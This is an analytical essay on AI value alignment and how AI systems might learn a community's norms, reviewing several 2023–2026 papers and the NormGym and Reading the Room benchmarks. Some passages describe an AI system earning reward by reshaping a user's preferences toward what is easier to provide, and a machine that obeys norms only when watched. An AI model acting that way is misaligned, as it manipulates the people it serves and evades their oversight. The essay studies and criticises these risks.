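"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes "thick models of value", which build in some account of what values and norms are without saying which ones people should have. The paper compares this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. For example, a model might count something as a norm only if a community practises or accepts it, if it helps people cooperate, or if it came from a legitimate process. Or it might accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, perhaps by accounting for something the old one left out. The hope is that systems built this way could tell values from cravings and passing fashions, and work out which norms apply around them and adjust to them.

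They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It is also less neutral than a grammar. The ban passes the tests of practice and acceptance, and it may even help the other 195 villagers cooperate. The ban fails if a norm must come from a legitimate process, but whoever builds the model must then define legitimacy, and the elders would say that their grandparents' meeting was legitimate. The builder must also decide how to tell whether a change of values corrects an oversight or creates one. The more of these questions the structure is built to settle, the closer it comes to a moral theory.

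### A list of values that nobody can do without

*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes a fixed list of five values: survival, "sustainable intergenerational existence", society, education and truth. People need food and shelter to live, and children if the species is to continue. They depend on one another, have to pass on what they know, and must know enough true things to stay alive. These are requirements for humanity as a whole, so an individual may choose to live alone or have no children.

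Hou and Green argue that nobody can coherently reject the list. If people valued the opposite of anything on it, humanity would die out, and no one would be left to value anything. Seeking extinction would be "valuing not valuing", which they consider absurd.

Valuing the end of all valuing would be terrible, but it isn't a contradiction. Someone might think life contains so much suffering that it would be better if all valuing stopped, and she can value that outcome while she is alive. The argument also has a gap like the one critics found in Korsgaard's, because it doesn't follow that whatever makes valuing possible is itself valuable.

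Most people would accept their list anyway, and it might be a sensible minimum for a powerful machine. But the village has survived for generations with the ban in place. It has a society, brings up its children and knows when the water is clean, so a machine could protect all five values there and still leave the family walking to the river. Hou and Green say the values are too abstract for judging a chatbot's answers, and that organisations need to work out more specific principles for each use. Those principles would have to cover how to treat a minority that the majority can survive without.

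### Working out values in use

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, doubt that anyone can settle a system's values before people use it. They think values depend on the situation, and that users are often the first to notice when a system has got them wrong. They asked 12 researchers who used chatbots in their work to keep a diary of answers that didn't fit, then discuss which values had been at stake and how they would like to respond. The participants mostly described unexpected answers, failed tasks and lapses in social manners, and seldom abstract ethical violations. They wanted ways to correct the chatbot, and some also wanted to be able to stop using it.

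Twelve researchers from the organisers' own academic networks can't tell us much about what other users want. The approach also gives a say only to the person talking to the machine. If a villager asks the machine to draw up a timetable for the well, he can correct anything that offends him, but the family, who have to live with it, aren't in the conversation.

Every method so far has another difficulty. If people work out what they value partly while using a machine, the machine may influence the answer.

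### A system that changes what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this the central problem. They take the word "constructive" partly from psychologists such as Piaget and use it to describe how they think preferences form. They think preferences have layers: passing wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and general values. These change over time, partly because of the tools people use.

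Some of the evidence that technology can change people's values comes from Facebook. In an experiment with 689,003 users, changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These results concern moods, habits and opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about deeper values. But people use some AI systems for hours every day, and it would be surprising if these systems affected only their moods.

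Kanwal and Tran describe the process as a series of steps. At each step there is a state of the world (x), the person's preferences (θ) and her beliefs (b). The system takes an action (a) within a design that determines how it presents things (m). Together these determine how likely each possible next step is:

(next x, next θ, next b) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the goal stays fixed while the system learns to reach it. But when the goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, the system's actions can change those preferences. The system can then earn its reward either by learning what the person wants or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

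Kanwal and Tran mention a video service that shows more and more short, fast clips because people enjoy them at once. Suppose a woman uses such a service every evening. At first she enjoys an evening of documentaries at 6 out of 10 and an evening of clips at 5. Each evening of clips raises her enjoyment of clips by half a point and lowers her enjoyment of documentaries by the same amount, while documentaries change neither. A system that maximized her enjoyment of the next evening alone would show her a documentary. One that maximized her total enjoyment over ten evenings would show her clips every time, because her enjoyment of them would rise from 5 to 9.5, for a total of 72.5, compared with 60 for ten evenings of documentaries.

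By the end she enjoys clips at 10 and documentaries at 1. If the company then asks which she prefers, she will sincerely say clips, and the system will seem to know her well. Whether it served her depends on which of her preferences we use:

| Preferences used to judge | Ten documentaries | Ten evenings of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 60 | 50 |
| Those she had each evening | 60 | 72.5 |
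| Those she had after the clips | 10 | 100 |

Nobody had to intend this. A system that learned from experience which choices led to high totals could arrive at the same plan without representing her preferences.

The example is more troubling for some constructivists than for realists. A realist can say that the clips were never worth ten evenings, and that the system only changed what the woman thinks. On Street's view, if the system changed enough of her values, she would really have more reason to watch clips than documentaries. A practice-based view could face a similar problem if millions of people used the same system and it gradually changed their shared norms. They might later judge the system by norms it had helped to create, and find that it met them.

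### Who decides which influence is acceptable?

Kanwal and Tran don't want to prevent all influence, which they think is impossible, and schools change what people want on purpose. They want a system to serve a person's well-being over time, as far as it can estimate this, within five limits:

1. It should not create too much conflict between layers of her preferences, for example between what she wants tonight and the kind of person she wants to be.
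2. At the end, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
3. It should not move her preferences too far from where they would have gone under some other policy, which serves as a baseline.
4. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit would not protect the woman in the example. Kanwal and Tran judge the outcome by the preferences she has at the end, and by then she is glad of the clips. The more completely the system has changed her, the more easily it satisfies this limit. The first limit might help, if she still thinks of herself as someone who likes to learn about the world and is uneasy about how she spends her evenings.

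The third looks more promising. Suppose the baseline is a service that shows only documentaries, and we measure the difference by adding the changes in her two scores. The difference rises by 1 each evening, from 0 on the first to 9 on the tenth, for a total of 45. A total limit of 20 would forbid ten evenings of clips, but a limit of 50 would allow them. If the baseline were instead a rival service that also shows clips every evening, the difference would be zero. Whether the clips are allowed therefore depends on the limit and the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran specify neither.

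A rule that avoided these choices might be too strict to be useful. Micah Carroll and colleagues, whose work Kanwal and Tran build on, considered allowing only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule would rule out the clips, because she would have rated them lower at the start. But it would also rule out a good teacher whose pupils hated the first month, and Kanwal and Tran expect that in real situations it would often recommend doing nothing.

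They acknowledge that their five limits aren't the only correct ones, and that someone has to judge which changes count as improvements. The user is the natural judge, but her answer may depend on whether we ask her before or after the change. The company knows most about how its system affects people and could let users choose a limit in advance, but it earns money from the time they spend watching. Legislators could set limits for everyone, as they do for advertising to children. That seems reasonable for cases like the video service, where nearly everyone can agree that people shouldn't lose the ability to enjoy long films unless they choose to.

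This is harder when people's present values are part of the problem. Suppose the villagers ask an AI system for advice, and it could gradually lead them to care about the family without telling them anything false. A strict limit on influence would forbid this and protect the ban along with everything else the villagers value. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when existing preferences involve discrimination. But if the villagers voted on how much the system may change them, the family would have five votes out of 200. The system's developers could overrule the vote because they think the ban is wrong, and in this case most outsiders would be glad if they did. But developers who were equally confident about a mistaken view could use the same power to spread it.

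## Can AI systems learn a community's norms by taking part in it?

Developers who don't want to choose everyone's values could build an AI system that learns the local norms wherever it works, as a new employee does. In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield recommends this over extracting people's preferences and embedding them in the system. She argues that shared norms organise human societies, keep changing, and can't be captured in a fixed document.

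Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell develop the proposal in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer on price, quality and reliability. A local official writes that the agent should drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The retailer never told the agent what to do in this case, and can't write instructions for every case. Human employees cope by asking what the law requires and what the people around them expect. But laws and customs have gaps too, and they change, so the agent can't just memorise them in advance.

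They conclude that such an agent needs normative competence, the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour prompted them and adjust its own behaviour accordingly. They distinguish this from normative compliance, keeping to a community's rules even when nobody is likely to punish a breach. A machine with competence alone might learn when the villagers are watching the well and jump the queue when they aren't.

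Current methods may be less rigid than this criticism suggests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's latest constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes fixed rules from judgement that "can adapt to novel situations". A system trained to use judgement should, in principle, cope better with changing norms. But even a system with excellent judgement can't deduce whether the people in a particular village queue or draw lots, so Hadfield and her co-authors are right that it has to learn such norms locally.

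### Why a group might want pointless rules

Many of the rules a newcomer has to learn seem to do nothing. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if obeying it gives someone else a direct material benefit, and silly if it doesn't. A speed limit is important in this sense and a dress code is silly, although people may care deeply about the silly rules they follow.

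Their example is an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day on their arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm afterwards. On nine foraging trips, ethnographers counted 402 arrows, but the men used only nine because they shot most of their game with shotguns. A system that looked only for what makes an arrow work would skip the smoking and use feathers of any colour. One man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. He is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, and the others mock him, which suggests that the usual ways of making arrows are rules and not just habits.

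Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to study what such rules might be good for. A group that relies on volunteers to punish wrongdoers is worth belonging to only if enough members would punish. In each simulated encounter that mattered, a member gained 1 if the bystander was willing to punish, because the would-be offender then obeyed the rule, and lost 1 otherwise. If a share θ of the members would punish, a member's expected gain from each such encounter is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, before subtracting the small amount she loses by showing that she would punish too. She is better off leaving if θ is below one half.

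Members have to estimate θ from what they have seen. A member whose experience amounts to 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates it at 30/50, or 0.6. To simulate a loss of confidence, the researchers replaced these counts with 1.2 and 0.8, which give the same estimate from much less evidence. If a confident member and a shaken one each then meet one person who won't punish, the confident member's estimate falls to 30/51, or 0.59, and the shaken member's falls to 1.2/3, or 0.4. The shaken member now has a reason to leave, although the group has not changed.

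Silly rules let a group member gather more evidence about whether others will punish violations, without risking much. When nine in ten encounters involved silly rules and showing a willingness to punish was only a slight burden, about three quarters of the groups whose confidence had been shaken lasted through a long simulation, with an average of 50 of their 100 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When the share of punishers really had fallen, to 0.4, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. When members were already confident, silly rules were only a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

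If the villagers had to wear hats at the well, a traveller could see every morning whether anyone still scolded people without hats, and guess from this whether they would scold a man who jumped the queue. This is a plausible benefit of the hat rule, but a simulation can't show that people keep such rules because of it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want AI systems to tell the two kinds of rule apart. A system that can't may expect dress codes to vary as little from place to place as rules against dangerous driving. It may also treat every rule as equally important when it can't follow them all. For example, a machine fetching water for a house fire should break a rule about wearing a hat rather than knock someone over.

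But this distinction doesn't separate good rules from bad ones. Whenever the excluded family stay away from the well, someone else gets water sooner. This definition therefore makes the ban an important rule, and a machine that followed the advice would take more care over the ban than over the rule about hats.

### Values as products of convention

A group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have proposed a more general account of how people absorb norms. An earlier version is *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). The latest, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), treats each adult as having something like a language model in the brain, already trained on the surrounding culture. On this theory, people mostly do what they think someone like them would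 do in the circumstances, usually without deliberating, and seldom calculate which action would best satisfy their preferences.

The account relies mainly on three definitions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is anything people do or say that conveys approval or disapproval. Behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and that convention is shared widely enough to operate between strangers. The 2024 version deals separately with friends and family, among whom appropriate behaviour depends on the history of the relationship.

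On this account, sanctions work mainly by informing people. If a woman tells her friend that it was disgraceful of the miller to push in, the friend learns something about what millers are allowed to do, and may frown at the next one who pushes in. The miller can't hear the remark, so it doesn't punish him.

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how people act on them. Leibo and colleagues instead treat preferences as results of experience and social life. For example, a villager who remembers helping his parents turn a certain family away may conclude that he is the kind of person who dislikes that family. He then acts accordingly, which gives him another memory of the same kind.

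Korsgaard and many other philosophers hope that people who reason well enough will accept the same basic morality. Leibo and colleagues don't assume this, because they think standards of good reasoning are also norms that communities enforce. For example, an economist who ignores the accepted theory of rational choice will have trouble publishing. Hadza bow makers in Tanzania make bows that supply most of their people's meat, but they don't understand some of the design trade-offs and often justify their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way. If communities have different standards of argument, arguing may not lead them to agree.

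This theory of how people come to value things is attractive, and it fits much of what psychologists have found about children. The argument that it is simpler than its rivals because it needs only one mechanism is weaker, since that mechanism is a network that has absorbed a whole culture, which isn't a simple thing to assume. The theory also begins with adults who already have a culture, so it explains little about wants that no culture taught them, such as thirst.

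It is also a theory of what people do, not what they have reason to do. Leibo and colleagues write that "there is no requirement for conventions and norms to be fair or efficient", so the ban is normative in their sense as long as the villagers keep enforcing it. Manne and Maclure make the further claim that practices give people reasons. A realist could reject that claim and still accept Leibo and colleagues' whole account of how the villagers came to behave as they do.

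### Fifty hidden norms

The theory predicts that newcomers will adopt a group's norms after watching whom its members sanction. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this. An AI model controlled a newcomer in a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine scripted characters. The newcomer had errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and the café had one norm that nobody told the newcomer about.

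The researchers invented 50 norms of four kinds. Access norms restrict where anyone may go, for example by forbidding one of the doors. Procedural norms restrict how people move, for example by allowing movement only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms give the queue an odd shape, such as a zigzag. Allocation norms govern who gets what, for example by reserving certain seats for people in orange shirts. All the norms are arbitrary, so that a model can't succeed by relying on what it learned about manners in training.

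Any character could break the norm, but one that did was marked with a red X, visible to everyone, for one turn. The newcomer lost 20 points for each breach and earned 10 for each completed errand. At least one other character always ignored the norm, so there were breaches to observe as well as good behaviour. After each turn the model could revise its written guess at the norm. After 200 turns the researchers stopped the revisions and gave the model new errands in which the shortest route always broke the norm.

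Claude Opus 5 completed its errands without a breach in 55.3% of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. The small open models almost always failed. In places they hadn't seen before, such as a library or a bank, the three leading models did only a little worse. They struggled mainly to find out what the norm was. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals if we ignore breaches, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm.

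The best human performance was 88.0%, but we can't use this to measure how much better people are than models. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. Li and colleagues counted only the best result for each norm because they wanted to check that people could solve the puzzles, not to measure the average person. All three companies also have stronger models now, so the models' scores don't show how well the best available models would do.

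The models' statements of the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that nobody could move within six squares of a person from another group. It kept this theory after seeing other characters make 173 such moves without a red X, and revised it only when it received a red X itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

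GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, judged these statements. Thirty people checked a sample of its ratings and agreed with about 70% of them, which is good enough for a difference this large. The models also tended to infer norms that didn't exist. When Opus 5 worked out a real norm, it often added false ones, and 43% of all the rules in its final statements were invented. In one case it described an oddly shaped queue correctly, then made up a route to the exit and several areas that people had to keep out of.

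Li and colleagues also tried to train a small model to do better. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. The most successful training combined two exercises, choosing a permissible move and judging whether someone else's move was permissible. It raised the model's score on the test norms from 0 to 13.7%, or 7 tests out of 51. Part of this improvement may be unrelated to norms, because the model also got better at reaching its goals. The model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

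Being able to learn a rule only by breaking it would be a serious weakness in a real community. Hadfield and her co-authors note that it limits how competent a person can be. A machine that has to push in at the well before it learns about the queue will annoy people once. Breaking a rule in a hospital could do more harm, so a machine working there should learn from what the nurses never do.

### Copying the habits along with the norm

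A newcomer also has to work out which of the things people do are required. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this with a debate. The newcomer, a small language model, had to answer difficult exam questions and could improve its answers by reading two other models' reasoning. Those two shared their reasoning only with models that followed a secret writing norm, and replied "No response" if the newcomer broke it. The 48 norms included using a certain symbol, writing more than a certain number of words, and replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble".

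A newcomer that only kept a record of its last ten debates hardly ever followed the norm, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. It did better when they added a separate component to work out the norm and edit its answers to fit. Some versions of this component copied the style of the other models' answers. Another compared accepted answers with unaccepted ones, and another tried to work out what each of the other models expected. Success still varied a great deal with the kind of norm and the model the component used.

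Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members some habits that weren't norms. In one debate, everyone had to include a star, but individual members also tended to use a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The newcomer's component inferred that every answer needed all four. The models that followed the norm best generally also copied the most habits. Components designed to attend to sanctions copied somewhat fewer.

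Copying the irrelevant habits may be reasonable, since leaving out a triangle might lose the newcomer a conversation and adding one takes no effort. To give copying a real downside, the researchers limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words and gave the others time-consuming habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. A newcomer that understood which behaviour mattered would have dropped the sonnet and kept the star. Instead, nearly all the models got worse at both answering the questions and following the norm, and the strongest lost more than half of its score on each.

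Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate without working out what the group enforces. They contrast this with children, who copy useless steps less often when copying has a downside for them, although, as we have seen, the evidence about children is mixed. The conclusion seems right for these models, but a word limit could also hurt their performance by leaving less room to think through a hard question.

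Li and colleagues ran a similar test with a better result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it took the pauses to mean that people were queueing and giving way to one another, and missed the rule about which door to use.

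The difference has several likely causes. Li and colleagues tested a strong model on norms it had already mastered, while Wynn and colleagues used a weak newcomer, though sometimes with a stronger model to help it. Feedback was also more specific in Li and colleagues' café, where a red X appears on a particular person just after a particular move. Wynn and colleagues' newcomer could learn from "no response" only that something was wrong with a whole page of writing, not what. The scoring differed too. A model that pauses after every step in the café can still finish its errands without a breach and get full marks, whereas Wynn and colleagues counted the copying itself.

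Real communities are probably more like the debate in this respect. People who disapprove of a newcomer often go quiet or stop inviting her, and she has to guess why. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sanctions are unusually clear, that real norms change, and that real people don't follow scripts.

### What would a perfect score show?

Better models may well pass both tests soon. A perfect score would show that a machine can find out which norms a community enforces and follow them. This descriptive learning would be useful, since people at a well mostly need a newcomer to wait its turn and not spill the water.

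Passing this test would not show that the machine had learned what anyone ought to do. The researchers chose arbitrary norms so that a newcomer could learn what to do only from the community's reactions. This is a sensible way to test whether a machine can learn unfamiliar norms, but it never gives a newcomer a good reason to disobey.

Seven of the eleven norms of allocation in NormGym depend on the colour of a character's shirt. Some require people in orange, green and blue to sit in different parts of the café or leave by different doors. Another forbids people from different groups to be in a certain area at the same time. A model gets full marks for following these rules, which would be rules of segregation if they sorted people by family instead of shirt colour.

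There is also no sign that the content of such norms makes them harder to learn. Opus 5 did worse on allocation (30.3%) than on queues (66.7%), but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation (48.5%) than on queues (20.8%). Allocation norms can be difficult because a newcomer may have to keep track of where people are and which group they belong to. The ban at the well is simpler. After a few mornings of frowns and scoldings, a competent machine would know that one family is not allowed to drink, just as it would know that everyone else has to queue.

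An actual chatbot in the village might well object to the ban because of what it learned in training, much as the traveller on the bench judges the villagers by the values she brought with her. With normative competence alone, it would know only that the villagers disapprove of objections.

### Learning how to contest a norm

Hadfield and her co-authors answer that communities have ways of changing their norms, and a competent newcomer has to learn these too. They say a community has "classification institutions", which settle what counts as punishable. A court or a legislature can do this, or people can do it informally by talking to and criticising one another. A stable order lets such an institution revise its decisions without chaos. They point out that the United States once did not require businesses to serve customers of all races, and now does.

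They also propose creating citizens' assemblies or juries to agree on standards for AI agents, keep those standards up to date and answer agents' questions about hard cases. The agent that received the official's letter could ask such a body whether it may drop the supplier. They say an agent also needs to be able to tell a deliberate breach, meant to challenge a norm, from an ordinary failure to follow it.

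This improves on the picture of a machine that only watches for frowns. Someone who knows how the villagers settle disputes, and that the family have complained, understands the ban better than someone who has seen only the scoldings, because she knows it is contested. Neither NormGym nor the debate tests for this kind of understanding, since nobody in them can object to a norm or propose a new one.

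But someone can know how to challenge a norm without knowing which norms to challenge. A machine that could help the family bring their case to a village meeting could just as easily help a rich man argue that he should never have to queue. Hadfield and her co-authors don't want AI agents to promote political views of their own, so people would have to choose which challenges to make. That seems wise, but it means a person has to recognize that the ban is wrong.

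They could reply that they are writing about democracies, whose institutions should reflect the equal worth of everyone and respond to all their members. Such institutions wouldn't allow the ban. But their general account of norms applies to any stable system of punishment, fair or unfair. The requirement of equal worth comes from their choice to support democracy. That choice is a good one, but an agent couldn't learn it by taking part in a community that didn't already accept it.

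Their measure of compliance has the same limitation. They borrow Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imaginary fair-minded observer who helps us judge our own conduct. Smith thought a good person avoids whatever deserves blame, even "though it should be blamed by nobody". Hadfield and her co-authors count how often an agent does something its community classes as punishable, whether or not anyone notices. A machine that secretly filled a bucket for the family's daughter would score worse, though Smith's spectator might well approve.

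They also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with people who break them. They worry that people will have less reason to behave well if they deal increasingly with machines that don't respond to how they behave. This is a reasonable concern about fraud, and they say that punishment should be fair. But punishment can sustain almost any rule, and machines may be very good at punishing. In the earlier example, a villager with an even chance of being caught lost 2.5 units on average by breaking a rule. She would still share her water if helping the family was worth 3 units to her. If machines raised the chance of being caught to 95%, she would stop sharing, because she would lose 4.75 units on average.

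In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised the related question of whether arbitrary rules might become reified once robots learned and enforced them. Leibo and colleagues give a reason to worry, because they think repetition, not reflection, changes the norms that people follow without thinking. A machine that turned the family away every day could reinforce the norm it was following by repeating it so often.

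*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests giving machines a standard that doesn't come from what people enforce. It treats a rule as a shortcut for working out what everyone affected would agree to. When the rule stops making sense, a machine can work out again what they would agree to. For example, it could conclude that a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles no longer matters once the emergency is over. At the well, it could conclude that everyone might agree to a rule like the queue, but probably not to the ban.

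This is a more promising way to tell the two rules apart, but it works only if the imagined agreement is fair. If the machine models the villagers as bargaining from their current positions, the stronger side may get its way. If it instead works out what rule everyone could accept for everyone, the ban fails, but then the machine is using a moral principle that its designers gave it. Hadfield and her co-authors would prefer that principle to come from an institution that listens to the people it governs. But the village's only such institution is the elders' meeting, which the family may not attend, and a competent newcomer would also learn the rule that keeps them out.
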